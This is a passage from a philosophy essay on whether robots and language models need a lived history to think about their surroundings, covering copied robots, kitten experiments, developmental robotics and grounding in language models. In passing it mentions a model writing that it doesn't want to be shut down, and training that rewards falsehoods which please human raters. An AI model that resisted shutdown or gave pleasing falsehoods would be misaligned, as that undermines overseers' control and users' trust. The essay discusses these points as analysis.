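3. So nobody could install it, and the only way to make a person is to let one live through a history.

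Language is his clearest example. He thinks people become speakers by taking part in conversations from birth, and that artificial persons would also have to belong to a community and take part in its history. He finds it hard to believe that Roy Batty, another replicant, could speak so wisely about his own death after only about four years of life.

The third step doesn't hold for an exact copy. The resident may slow down near the filing cabinet without a separate record that makes it do so, but the habit still depends on how the resident's parts are arranged, and the scanner copied that arrangement. Di Paolo grants something like this in the abstract, but sees no conceivable technology that could make such a copy of a human being.

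The first step is a bigger problem for the copy, because part of an agent's past lies outside the agent. Suppose the staff have come to trust the resident with confidential post, and one of them has promised to fix its squeaking wheel. They have no such relationship with the copy, and nobody has promised it anything. Di Paolo therefore gives a good reason to think that biographical situatedness requires a lived past, at least for anything like a person. His argument doesn't settle whether *C* is about the charger.

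### The case for present structure

On the opposite view, an agent's past matters only because of the structure and dispositions it leaves behind. Chella and Manzotti give the example of muscles, which need gravity and exercise to develop, but once developed can pull by contracting their fibres, whatever happened to them before. Similarly, the immune system has to meet the chickenpox virus before it can make the right antibodies, but afterwards it can make them by itself. According to Chella and Manzotti, most neuroscientists think that the brain likewise needs surroundings to develop, but is then sufficient for consciousness on its own. Chella and Manzotti accept that something can need a past and later work without it, but argue that nobody has shown that consciousness is like this.

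The comparison with muscles is convincing for abilities. Doctors can protect a patient for a while with antibodies from other people's blood, even if she has never been exposed to the virus. The copy can use a map that another robot learned, and the chance robot's map works just as well. But the comparison extends to whether a map is about the charger only if being about something is an ability, like pulling. If it is more like being sunburned, which depends on what caused the burn, the comparison doesn't apply.

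*What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (Richmond 2025) gives a better argument for looking at the present. Defenders of history often dismiss Swampman as too fantastic to tell us about science. On Millikan's account, the members of a scientific kind are alike for a reason, such as common ancestry, and Swampman resembles other people only by luck. Richmond agrees that this makes Swampman a poor example of a thinker, but we can still use him to test whether scientific explanations depend on a past, by removing the past and checking whether they still work. Neuroscientists reason this way when someone loses part of the brain and keeps an ability. A physics teacher could do the same for a student who believes that quantum mechanics requires conscious observers, by describing a laboratory in a universe that has none.

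By this method, whether science needs a robot's past depends on which fact we want to explain. We can explain why the resident turns left at the partition by describing *C* and the signals it sends to the wheels. The same explanation works for the chance robot, so the resident's year adds nothing to it. But the past does help to explain why *C* fits this office. The resident explored the office and the copy came from a robot that had explored it, whereas the chance robot's map fits by luck.

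Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, hold that a living thing's internal dynamics determine what in the world is relevant to it. For example, radiation that an organism can't detect doesn't exist from its point of view, even if the radiation kills it. They say these dynamics come from the history of the species and the organism's own development, so the past can matter through the present. If only the present dynamics determine what is relevant, a duplicate of a shrimp that arose by chance would have the same environment as the shrimp, despite lacking its history. Brizio and Tirassa limit their discussion to living things and reject the idea that minds are computations, so they don't offer this as an argument about robots.

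Thoughts about particular things are the hardest case for the present-structure view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both women, so its likeness to Judy can't be what makes it a photograph of her. The obvious answer is that Judy was in front of the camera.

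The robots can be in a similar position. Suppose there is an identical office upstairs, with its own charger, and both robots are in the basement. The resident is being stored there, and the chance robot has come straight from the scrapyard. *C* fits both offices equally well. In the resident, it is presumably about the downstairs charger, because that is where *C* formed. Nothing about the chance robot makes its *C* about one charger rather than the other. Someone who thinks only present structure matters can say that *C* isn't about a particular charger in either robot, only about chargers in places with that layout. That might be acceptable for robots, but it is hard to believe that a father thinking about one of his identical twins while both are at school isn't thinking about that twin in particular.

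So an agent's past probably matters in itself when the agent thinks about a particular thing that is out of reach. It is less clear that the past matters in itself when the robot is facing the charger, because the robot's present contact with the charger could determine which charger *C* is about.

### Three middle positions

Some positions give the past a role without requiring that a robot has spent its whole life in the room. They are all compatible with *C* being about the charger in the resident, but they differ on what *C* is about in the other two robots.

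| What gives *C* its content | The copy, when switched on | The chance robot, when it forms | The chance robot, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to keep the robot going | Not yet | Not yet | About the charger |
| Inheriting the original's history | About the charger | About nothing | About nothing, by inheritance alone |
| Dealing with the office for a while | Not yet | About nothing | About the charger |

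**Current maintenance.** *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a compromise in which content requires structures that get a function from whatever keeps them in existence. When *C* leads a robot to the charger, the robot keeps running and *C* continues to exist, so a single successful trip could give *C* a function. The resident's year would not give the copy's *C* a function, but one successful trip by the copy could.

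The problem with this view is that many thoughts would have no content, because they do nothing to keep the thinker going. For example, a record of the filing cabinet's colour makes no difference to whether the robot survives. The staff may also maintain the robot because they find it useful, and a critic could then say that *C* derives its function from them. Richmond mentions another option, due to Bence Nanay, on which functions are forward-looking rather than backward-looking. This could give *C* a function in all three robots, but its defenders would have to answer Millikan's question about which possible situations count.

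**Inheritance.** The copy is the most practical case, because a company can train one robot and install what it learned in ten thousand others. Davidson's story doesn't settle whether the copy inherits the resident's history, since Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, whereas the copy resembles the resident because of the scan. Millikan's ideas are more favourable to the copy. She thinks copying is one reason members of a species are alike, and notes that a person tomorrow will be "a sort of copy" of the person today. The resident's own memories may have moved from one chip to another during the year. If the move didn't break their connection with the charger, it is hard to see why the scan would.

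One drawback is that the copy can't inherit everything. It has a record of hitting the filing cabinet in June, but it didn't exist in June. The record can refer to the right cabinet and still be wrong about who hit it, so the copy may have false thoughts about its own life even when its thoughts about the office are true.

What counts as copying is also unclear. Suppose an engineer looks around the office and types a map into a new robot. This information also came from the office. If the new robot inherits a history from the engineer, so does the planner that drove into the chair, because someone made its floor plan. If the new robot doesn't, we need to explain why a scanner can pass on a history but an engineer can't. Riegler would exclude both robots, because neither developed its competence for itself.

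The copy's individual history is only a day long. If the copy is already situated, the designer's *H* would have to include what happened to the robot it came from, as well as what has happened to the copy itself.

Davidson allowed that an artificial or accidental creature could think, and said in a footnote that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history. After a week of trips to the charger, the chance robot would have such a history, and so would the copy. If the copy doesn't inherit the original robot's history, it has to wait as long as the chance robot does, even though everything in its memory came from a robot that knew the office.

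So *C* comes to be about the charger at some point during the week, although nothing inside the robot needs to change. Similarly, a man can become a grandfather without any change in himself. But the robot's thoughts would acquire content at different times. *C* might be about the charger by Wednesday, while a record of a cupboard that the robot never visits might be about nothing for years. Millikan thinks that reference requires a suitable evolutionary history as well as time.

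Waiting may not help on Dretske's theory either, because *C* has to get its function from learning. The chance robot already reaches the charger every time, so it has nothing to learn. Dretske could say that repeated success counts as learning if it keeps *C* in place. Otherwise, a chance robot that had to learn its way around because its map was bad would have thoughts about the office sooner than one whose map was perfect from the start.

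## What kind of development could produce a situated agent?

The resident robot got to know the office by driving around it, running out of power and trying again, among people who sometimes got in its way. An engineer who wanted another robot to become equally at home there would need to know which parts of this history mattered. The robot may need to move itself, learn things in a certain order, grow up among others, or learn in the office and keep changing afterwards. Studies of animals, people and robots provide some evidence on each of these, but nearly all of them measure what the learner can do.

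### Walking kittens and riding kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published a study of ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in complete darkness until the experiment began. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, harnessed to one end of a pivoting bar. Its partner rode in a small box at the other end. When the walker moved or turned, the bar moved the rider in the same way, so both kittens saw much the same scenes. The rider could move its head and legs, but its steps had no effect on where it went. The kittens spent the rest of the day in the dark with their mothers and littermates.

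Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table. A kitten with normal experience stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. They also tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and a drop below the other. The walkers stretched out their paws and always stepped down on the shallow side. The riders didn't stretch out their paws and chose the deep side about half the time, although their pupils reacted normally to light. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders passed both tests.

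Held and Hein concluded that kittens have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the kittens that rode instead of walking had just been frightened or out of practice at using their legs. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. Fear or lack of practice would have affected it whichever eye was open.

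But the kitten may also have paid less attention while riding. Richard Walk and colleagues tested this in 1988 with kittens that couldn't walk around. Some watched toy cars race on a track, and others drove a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid attention in these ways could tell the deep side from the shallow side, but kittens that got a similar amount of light with nothing to hold their attention could not. Several researchers had also struggled to reproduce Held's related results with people. So the original kitten experiment is good evidence that riding passively is a poor way to learn, but it doesn't show that walking is the only good way.

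These results also depend on what we count as moving oneself. An animal can start a movement, control it as it happens, or track its effects, and it can do some of these without the others. The kittens in the carts started and stopped their own movement without walking. The kittens watching the toy cars stayed in place, but they could follow the cars with their eyes and heads.

Mototaka Suzuki, Dario Floreano and Ezequiel Di Paolo tried a similar comparison on a wheeled robot in 2005. The connections that processed its camera images developed either while the robot moved itself or while something else moved it. The two histories led to different connections and different behaviour. A robot presumably can't be bored, so the source of movement can make a difference without boredom. A robot that drives itself towards certain things also collects different images to learn from.

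### Controlling the camera

Sensory substitution experiments, in which a device turns the input for one sense into signals for another, compare people in a similar way. According to the theory of sensorimotor contingencies, Bach-y-Rita's volunteers had to move the camera themselves to learn how the vibrations on their skin changed as they moved.

Briscoe (2015) offers a different explanation in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*. Something that vibrates against a person's back is usually touching it, so the brain has no reason to infer a more distant cause. If the vibrations change whenever she turns a camera, something pressed against her is unlikely to be the cause. To work out where an object is, her brain also needs information about where the camera is pointing, which it has if she is the one moving it. On this account, controlling the camera matters because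 of the information it provides, which she could in principle get in another way.

An experiment by Joshua Siegle and William Warren shows how this could work. They attached a light sensor to a person's index finger and a small motor to her back, which vibrated whenever the finger pointed at a lamp. People learned to judge how far away the lamp was by sweeping an arm back and forth. In the simplest case, the lamp is straight ahead, and she moves her finger sideways and turns it until the motor vibrates again:

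> distance = sideways movement ÷ tan(angle turned)

If she moves her finger 40 centimetres and has to turn it about 22 degrees to keep it pointing at the lamp, the lamp is about a metre away. She has to know her finger's position and angle, but the calculation doesn't depend on who moved it.

Studies of adults wearing prisms that shift everything they see to one side also support Briscoe. Held and his colleagues found that people learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. People who moved the wheelchair with their own hands didn't adapt either, so controlling where they went was not enough. Briscoe points to later experiments in which people adapted while someone else moved their limbs, or even while they kept still, provided the conflict between where a limb looked to be and where it felt to be was obvious. So moving themselves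 helps adults adapt but isn't necessary. But these adults had all spent their lives moving, so the experiments don't show whether someone who had never moved could learn to see.

Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, tested what people notice first. They blindfolded 60 novices and gave them headphones with a hidden camera on top. The headphones played the camera's picture as sound. For 48 of the participants, the sound changed as they moved their heads or a glowing object. The other 12 heard recordings from earlier participants. Everyone then rated seven possible explanations of the sounds.

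Each person was scored from −10 to 10 on how far she had grasped that her movements affected the sound. People whose movements did affect it averaged 3.9, and those who heard recordings averaged −4.3. The first group averaged only 0.4 for inferring that there was an object. They then held up a sheet of cardboard, which cut off the sound when it came between the camera and the object. Their average rating for the correct explanation rose from 5.2 to 7.3 out of 10, making it the most popular explanation.

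So noticing that one controls a signal is different from taking the signal to come from an object. An engineer could use this by giving a young robot plenty of chances to hide things and uncover them again. But Auvray and colleagues measured what participants thought explained the signal, and all the participants already knew about objects and cameras. The recordings also removed useful information along with control, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. A review, *Designing sensory-substitution devices*, recommends active training because it helps people attribute the stimulation to outside objects, which is sensible on either theory.

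If Briscoe is right, a robot could learn a lot without moving itself. It can use sensors in its joints to track where its camera is pointing, even when an engineer moves its head. It can also learn from recordings that match another robot's commands with what that robot saw, which a riding kitten doesn't have. Some learning doesn't require the robot to move at all. *Human Experience And Robotic Experience*, by Incao, Mazzola and colleagues, describes how the humanoid robot iCub could form a map of its body surface from touches on its artificial skin, without anyone programming the map in advance. These are reasons to think a robot's early life could be more passive than a kitten's and still give it the same skills.

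### Order and curiosity

Young animals have to acquire some skills in a certain order. Hein says in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that kittens cannot learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight. Other skills have to be relearned. Karen Adolph found that a baby who has learned which drops are too risky to crawl down doesn't automatically avoid them when she starts to walk, and has to learn again what her new way of moving allows. These findings are about how particular animals develop, and they don't rule out building a robot that can reach before it can move around.

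Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it than to program an adult mind. He attributed an adult's mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience, which is close to the division between *A* and *H*. He hoped that a child's mind would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Teachers would give the machine instructions as well as rewards and punishments, which he thought would carry too little information on their own.

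Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed a research programme called autonomous mental development in 2001. Engineers write a developmental program before they know which tasks the robot will face. After they switch the robot on, people can teach it only through its sensors and motors, much as they would teach a child. The engineers may not reprogram it for each new task. Weng's robot SAIL learned to drive along corridors after a person had steered it through them.

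In *Enaction as a Conceptual Framework for Developmental Cognitive Robotics*, Vernon (2010) distinguishes development from learning. A robot learns when it adjusts the numbers in a model it already has, and it develops when it produces a new model. For example, a robot with a model of how far it travels for each turn of its wheels is learning when it corrects that model on a thick carpet. It is developing if it starts to represent doors as things that open and close, when nobody gave it a way to do so. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a large neural network, where forming a new model also consists of adjusting numbers.

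Weng's robots still depended on people to decide what came next. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner designed a robot that could decide for itself, and published the results in 2007. It was a small robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy that it could bite and another that it could hit. It could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch and bite. It chose what to do like this:

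1. Before each action, it predicted what its sensors would register afterwards, and it then recorded how wrong the prediction was.
2. It grouped similar situations and actions together, splitting a group when it became too large, and kept a separate predictor for each group.
3. For each group, it worked out its recent learning progress, which was the average error some time ago minus the average error now.
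4. It usually chose an action from the group with the most progress, and sometimes chose at random.

Suppose the error for hitting a toy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, so the learning progress is 0.2. The error for staring at a blank wall has stayed at 0, and the error for watching a randomly flickering light has stayed at 0.5, so the progress for both is 0. The robot keeps hitting the toy. A robot that only looked for surprises would keep watching the light, because the error is highest there.

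At first the robot moved more or less at random. It then spent a while on one kind of movement at a time, such as biting, regardless of where the toys were. Later it aimed its movements at the toys, but often tried to bite the one it could only hit. In the end it mostly used the movement that worked on each toy. The details varied from run to run. In a related experiment, a second robot answered the first robot's sounds, and the first robot also came to focus on making sounds towards the second.

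The designers didn't program this order, so the experiment shows that a fairly simple rule can produce something like developmental stages. But they did choose the three kinds of movement, the signals that detected a toy, and learning progress as the goal. Riegler would count a sensor that already reports objects as a case of the PacMan syndrome. The experiment also didn't show that a robot has to learn in this order, since engineers could install the finished predictors directly.

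It is also unclear whether development of this kind gives a robot thoughts about its surroundings. The dog's predictions about how a toy would behave could be wrong, and it corrected them by interacting with the toy, which is better evidence of reference than a label typed in by a programmer. Vernon, however, holds that the knowledge a developing system builds "says nothing at all about what is really out there" and only has to help the system keep going. On that view, development guarantees at most a model that works. If we want the dog's states to be about the toy, we need to add something to the theory, such as one of the accounts of function or causal history from the previous section.

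### Growing up among others

Human children have help working all this out. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that a child's higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later inside the child. In his best-known example, a baby reaches for an object that is too far away. His mother treats the failed reach as a request and hands him the object. The baby eventually notices how she responds to the movement and starts using it to point.

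In 2003 Jessica Lindblom and Tom Ziemke brought Vygotsky's theory into the discussion of humanoid robots. They used the term *social situatedness* for the idea that an individual's intelligence needs a social and cultural setting to develop. This is close to the biographical sense of "situated". *Embodied and Situated Cognition* (Almeida e Costa and Rocha, 2005) summarises a similar argument by Linda Smith and Michael Gasser that giving a machine a body isn't enough. Babies build on what they have already learned, especially from other people, and language is one of the regularities they find around them.

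Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues tried to give a robot some of this experience by teaching it to imitate faces. The robot made different expressions while a person copied them, which gave it examples that matched its own motor positions with what it saw on the person's face. After that it could copy the person. This is evidence that another agent can supply useful training, because the robot can't see its own face. It was much less than what Vygotsky had in mind, though, since the robot had no requests of its own for the person to answer.

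Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that other people matter to reference as well as to skill. Suppose a child says "table" whenever she sees one. Her response has many causes, including the table, the light coming off it and the activity in her eyes, so we need to explain why the word is about the table and not one of the other causes. Davidson's answer was that another person responds both to the table and to the child's response. On his account, the word is about the table because the table is the shared cause of the two people's responses. He thought a creature that had never had this kind of exchange would have no thoughts at all.

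This is a good suggestion for how a word gets its public meaning, but it is harder to accept as an account of every thought. The person sweeping her finger back and forth also found where two lines met, and she did it alone. A robot that can approach a charger from two directions, find it missing and look for it elsewhere already has some way of distinguishing the charger from the pattern on its camera. If the robot needs power, the charger's absence also corrects it, contrary to Davidson's possible reply that only other people can.

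Stuart (2011), in *Enkinaesthesia*, makes the strongest claim about the need for others, though her claim is about conscious agency, not just situatedness. By "enkinaesthesia" she means a felt, two-way exchange in which agents affect one another's movements and muscle tension, whether through touch, such as a hug, or just a look. For example, someone who notices a stranger watching her may stiffen and become self-conscious, then relax if the stranger turns out to be a friend. Stuart thinks a conscious agent must be able to take part in such exchanges with objects as well as people.

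Stuart traces these exchanges back to the womb, where a foetus moves within seconds when its mother laughs or coughs. This shows that two bodies influence each other very early, but not that the foetus feels anything or that consciousness requires such a start. Stuart also says that a machine could take part in these exchanges only if it had qualia. This makes her proposal hard to use as a method for building a conscious machine, because an engineer would need a machine that already feels before the exchanges could begin. Stuart could say that feeling and these exchanges develop together, but she doesn't explain how that would begin in a robot, and she remains agnostic about whether conscious machines are possible.

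The kittens also suggest that contact with others isn't enough for learning to see depth. The riders went back to their mothers and littermates every day, just as the walkers did, and still stepped onto the deep side. Such contact may be necessary, though, for learning a language or becoming a trusted member of an office.

### From a simulator to a workbench

Many robots now begin their training in a simulator, where thousands of copies can fall over without breaking anything. Domain randomisation deals with the reality gap between simulators and the world by varying the simulation from trial to trial. In one trial the floor might be slippery and the camera image dark, and in the next the robot's arm might be heavier and its motors slower. A controller that copes with all of these has a good chance of coping with the real robot, because the real robot is like one more variation.

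In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand's controller to handle a Rubik's cube, entirely in simulation. The controller learned how to hold and turn the cube, while a separate, conventional program worked out which face to turn. On the real hand, it completed 60% of attempts at moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of attempts at the hardest ones. The controller also had a short-term memory and had learned to work out how the hand and cube in front of it were behaving. When something changed during a trial, its performance dipped and then recovered.

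Practice on real equipment can raise success much further. Jianlan Luo and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2025 on robot arms that learned, without a simulator, tasks such as plugging a memory card into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. People first demonstrated each task, and the robot then practised, usually for 1 to 2.5 hours, while a person stepped in to correct it. Controllers that had practised succeeded in all their trials, while those that only imitated people succeeded in about half on average. For the timing belt, the success rate was 2% without practice and 100% with it.

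These performance results show that practice with the actual belt can teach a robot things that demonstrations leave out, such as how to recover when the belt slips. They don't show that the robot has thoughts about the belt, or that it had to practice on the real one. Training in a simulator that reproduced the belt well enough might give the same success rate.

Domain randomisation is meant to stop a robot from depending on any particular place, which makes it an odd history for a situated agent. A robot trained in ten thousand random offices may drive well in this one within seconds, and so be highly situated in the real-time sense. But its training doesn't single out this office, so it can't think about the charger behind the partition until it has found the charger or received information about it.

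A robot trained in a simulator built from a scan of this particular office, however, could arrive already knowing its way to the charger, like the copy of the resident. The scanner supplied information from the real office, and the robot learned from it by trying out its own movements in the simulator. Riegler would probably count this as development in the simulated office, not the real one. That seems too strict if the robot can use what it learned to find the real charger and correct its mistakes when the staff move the furniture.

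### Learning after the robot starts work

Engineers often stop a robot's learning when they send it to a customer, because a fixed controller is easier to test. The robot still has an individual history, since things keep happening to it, but those events may have no lasting effect on it. If the staff move the charger in August, a robot with a fixed controller and no memory will search behind the partition every evening from then on.

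A fixed controller doesn't always have this result, because the robot may also keep a map that it can change. If it records the charger's new position there, its surroundings have changed it in a lasting way, even though its neural network hasn't changed. So to tell whether a robot still has a history that matters to it, we have to ask whether anything that happens to it can affect what it does much later, not just whether its network is learning.

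People can lose part of this ability too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. He still knew much about his earlier life and could hold a conversation. When Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. His case shows that a person can be situated, and conscious, without keeping a record of recent events. It doesn't show what would happen if all lasting change stopped, because his skills still improved.

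Letting a robot keep learning is technically difficult. When a neural network trains on a new task, it tends to get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A robot that adapted to a new kitchen might no longer be able to work in the old one. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This requires storing some of the robot's past experience, often on a company's computers instead of in the robot.

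In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, reported that a later model, π\*0.6, improved with practice. Robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes while people sometimes took over to correct them. A second network estimated at each moment how close the robot was to finishing. The company then retrained the model on all this experience, labelling which actions had brought the robot closer to success, and put the new version back on the robots. On some of the hardest tasks, retraining more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour and roughly halved the failures, and one robot made coffee for 13 hours.

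This is some of the best evidence that robots can go on improving from their own work. But π\*0.6 learned in batches, after the company had collected the data, so a robot that spilled coffee didn't necessarily do anything differently an hour later. The reports also give measures of how well and how fast the robots worked. Incao and colleagues point out that data that helps a robot with a task is still far from human experience, in which people interpret new events using their own motives and memories. The espresso results don't suggest that the robot had come any closer to such experience.

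When robots learn together, it is also harder to say whose history shaped each one. In 2023 Alexander Herzog and colleagues at Google described 23 robots that sorted rubbish in three office buildings. The robots had practised in simulation, in special classrooms and at work, and all their training data, which came to 9,527 hours, went into a shared controller. One robot could therefore get better at sorting cups because another had dropped some in a different building.

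Sharing makes the robots more competent, since no single robot could have collected so many examples in the time, but it makes them less biographically situated because each robot's own past matters less. If we removed everything that had happened to one of the 23 robots, its controller would hardly change, whereas the resident would lose its way to the charger. An engineer could combine the two designs by giving the robots a shared controller for handling objects and each robot a private map and record. The private part could be fairly small and still contain everything the robot had learned about its own office.

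## Can training on text give a language model a history that situates it?

The 23 sorting robots shared one controller, so each robot's own past had little effect on what it did. A large language model, the neural network behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, is shared even more widely, since the same network may take part in millions of conversations at once. It learns mostly from text, before it has dealt with any particular office or person. So it has an enormous past, but it is unclear which individual that past belongs to and whether it gives that individual any surroundings.

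Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make a chatbot. The engineers first train a network on text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. If *p* is the probability the network gave to that token, the error is −ln *p*, so raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the error from about 1.6 to 0.9. The engineers then train the network further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its own answers. After that, the company usually runs many copies with the weights fixed, so a conversation changes the text a copy is working from but not its weights.

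### Which individual would have the history?

The weights have the longest history, since all of the training went into them. But two people may be talking to the same weights at once, and neither conversation affects the other or the weights. If an agent has a history that matters to it only while events can affect what it does much later, the history of the weights ends when training ends.

Each conversation has its own past. If a user mentions at the start that her charger is broken, the model can take this into account an hour later. But a conversation is an odd sort of individual. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds pointed out in 2023 that a model playing twenty questions may claim to have thought of an object without having settled on one. If the player gives up and has the model generate the answer twice, it may name two different objects that both fit all its earlier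 replies. The player can also go back, change a question and continue from there, so the same conversation can develop in more than one way.

The third candidate is an agent with lasting memory, a program that repeatedly calls a language model, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and gives it notes from earlier sessions. Suppose two agents use the same weights, but one takes bookings for a school and the other for a garage. Deleting the garage agent's notes would erase everything it had learned about the garage. Its individual history is therefore in the notes, even though most of its abilities come from the weights.

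Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about their paper of the same name, ask which part of such a system has states that are about things. It could be the base model, the temporary state of the whole program, a planning module, or the loop of tool use over time. They suggest that different parts may get their content from different histories. That seems right for the garage agent, whose grasp of what a garage is could come from training and whose knowledge of this garage could come from its notes. The whole agent is then the best candidate for the individual, and training is more like the copy's inheritance from the resident robot than the resident's year in the office. But if the company installs new weights and keeps the notes, it is hard to say whether it is still the same agent.

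### What text leaves out

Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, give three reasons to doubt that language models are conscious. The first is that the models' input has little contact with the world. They use von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the part of the world an organism can perceive, and think that a language model's input differs more from ours than a bat's does.

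Many models now take in pictures and sound as well as text, and robots such as π0.5 use related networks to turn camera images into movement. Aru and colleagues expected engineers to give models richer inputs, but denied that this would be enough. Someone in a flotation tank stays conscious while sensing very little, and they think that only an agent with needs and goals can have an Umwelt.

Their second reason is architectural. In mammals, dense loops connect the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to the theory they favour, certain large neurons in the cortex combine signals about the outside world with signals from within the brain only during conscious states. Language models have nothing like these neurons. Their absence is a reason to doubt that language models are conscious, but it doesn't show that they aren't situated, because a bacterium has no thalamus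 and still responds to its surroundings.

Aru and colleagues also point out that the wiring of this system stays the same in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when consciousness disappears. If they are right, an architecture, meaning a lasting organisation, can't be sufficient for consciousness even if it copies a brain exactly, because the parts also have to be working in the right way at the time.

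The third reason is that living things evolved and developed by keeping themselves going, whereas a language model can write that it doesn't want to be shut down and lose nothing when someone shuts it down. This is still true of newer models, but this reason repeats the argument about stakes and would count equally against most robots.

Shanahan has a different worry about conversational agents without bodies. He requires an encounter in a shared world, which a text-only chatbot can't offer, and he has also argued that nothing counts as having beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. If someone tells a chatbot that the charger is behind the partition, and the staff then move the charger, the chatbot can't go and look. This is a good criticism of a model that has only text to go on, but it is weaker against an agent that can check its beliefs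 by opening a web page or querying a sensor.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and answers one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut, so when it sends the signals for "coconut" it seems to mean nothing by them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be found out when the islander asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Today's models answer questions like that quite well, which counts against the prediction but doesn't show that the octopus's signals are about coconuts.

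### Words that refer through other people

Saul Kripke argued that someone who has never met Feynman, and knows only that he was a physicist, can still refer to him because she learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. As Millière and Buckner explain, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this idea to language models. On this view, if a model belongs to a linguistic community with the right links to coconuts, its word "coconut" refers to coconuts, even if it has few true beliefs about them.

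Kripke thought each speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she got it from, and a model may have no intentions. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue earlier patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough for a name to keep its reference. But models also seem to invent names, such as a name for part of a picture they have just made out of typed characters, and repetition can't explain what a new name refers to.

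Even without that difficulty, the argument would show only that the model's words refer to coconuts. The words on a photocopied page also refer to coconuts, though the photocopier has no thoughts about them. Referential situatedness requires thoughts and goals about the world, so we need to know whether anything inside the model is about coconuts.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), that something could be. A state inside a system refers to a thing if it meets two conditions:

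- **Information.** The state has the right causal and informational links to the thing, which can be indirect.
- **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carried that information, and so gave it the function of carrying it.

Text can meet the first condition, because people write about coconuts partly as a result of seeing, opening and eating them. Predicting text doesn't obviously meet the second. Suppose most websites wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. A network trained only to predict the next word would score well by producing "Sydney", so its training would favour states that track what people write. If engineers then trained it to be accurate, it would score well only by producing "Canberra", which would favour states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on this later training. They also suggest, more tentatively,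 that prediction may be enough in a closed domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the board helps the network predict legal moves.

Their argument depends on what the later training rewards. A person who ranks two answers can only go by what she believes, so a falsehood that convinces her is rewarded as much as the truth. The model's states may then survive training because they produce answers that please the people ranking them. The argument is stronger when answers are tested directly, as when engineers run the model's program to see whether it works.

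Wojciech Kryszak raises another problem in a comment on the blog post. Engineers also tune simple controllers to guide successful behaviour, so it isn't clear why tuning should give content to a language model's states but not to a controller's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have very simple content, because they deny that content implies understanding, a mind or consciousness. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that they haven't solved the grounding problem.

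David Chalmers argued in 2023 that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never sensed anything. It could wonder whether there is a largest prime number, or be certain of its own existence. If he is right, we can't infer that a language model has no thoughts just because it has no senses. But it is harder to see how a pure thinker could have thoughts about a particular office. Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem, thinks people can learn many words from other words, but only because they have already learned enough words by dealing directly with the things those words stand for.

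### Knowing about offices without being in one

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a language model has states about offices, chargers and Oslo, it doesn't follow that the model is in an office or in Oslo, or that it takes itself to be. The philosopher John Perry described a man with amnesia, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a detailed account of the library and a biography of himself. However much he reads, he won't know who or where he is until he can connect one of these descriptions with "I" and "here". A model trained only on text is in much the same position, except that Lingens can also look around the library and the model can't observe its surroundings.

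Time raises the same problem. A model's training data stops at some date, and its weights contain no information about how long ago that was, so companies often include the current date in the model's input. This is like marking the robot's position on the planner's floor plan, except that the model can't work out the date from what it senses.

A conversation does give a model some surroundings, since the model's answers affect the messages it receives next. This makes the model a little situated in real time, though less than the steering robot, because the conversation usually pauses until someone replies. If the woman in Oslo goes to bed and replies in the morning, the night has no effect on the model unless she mentions it.

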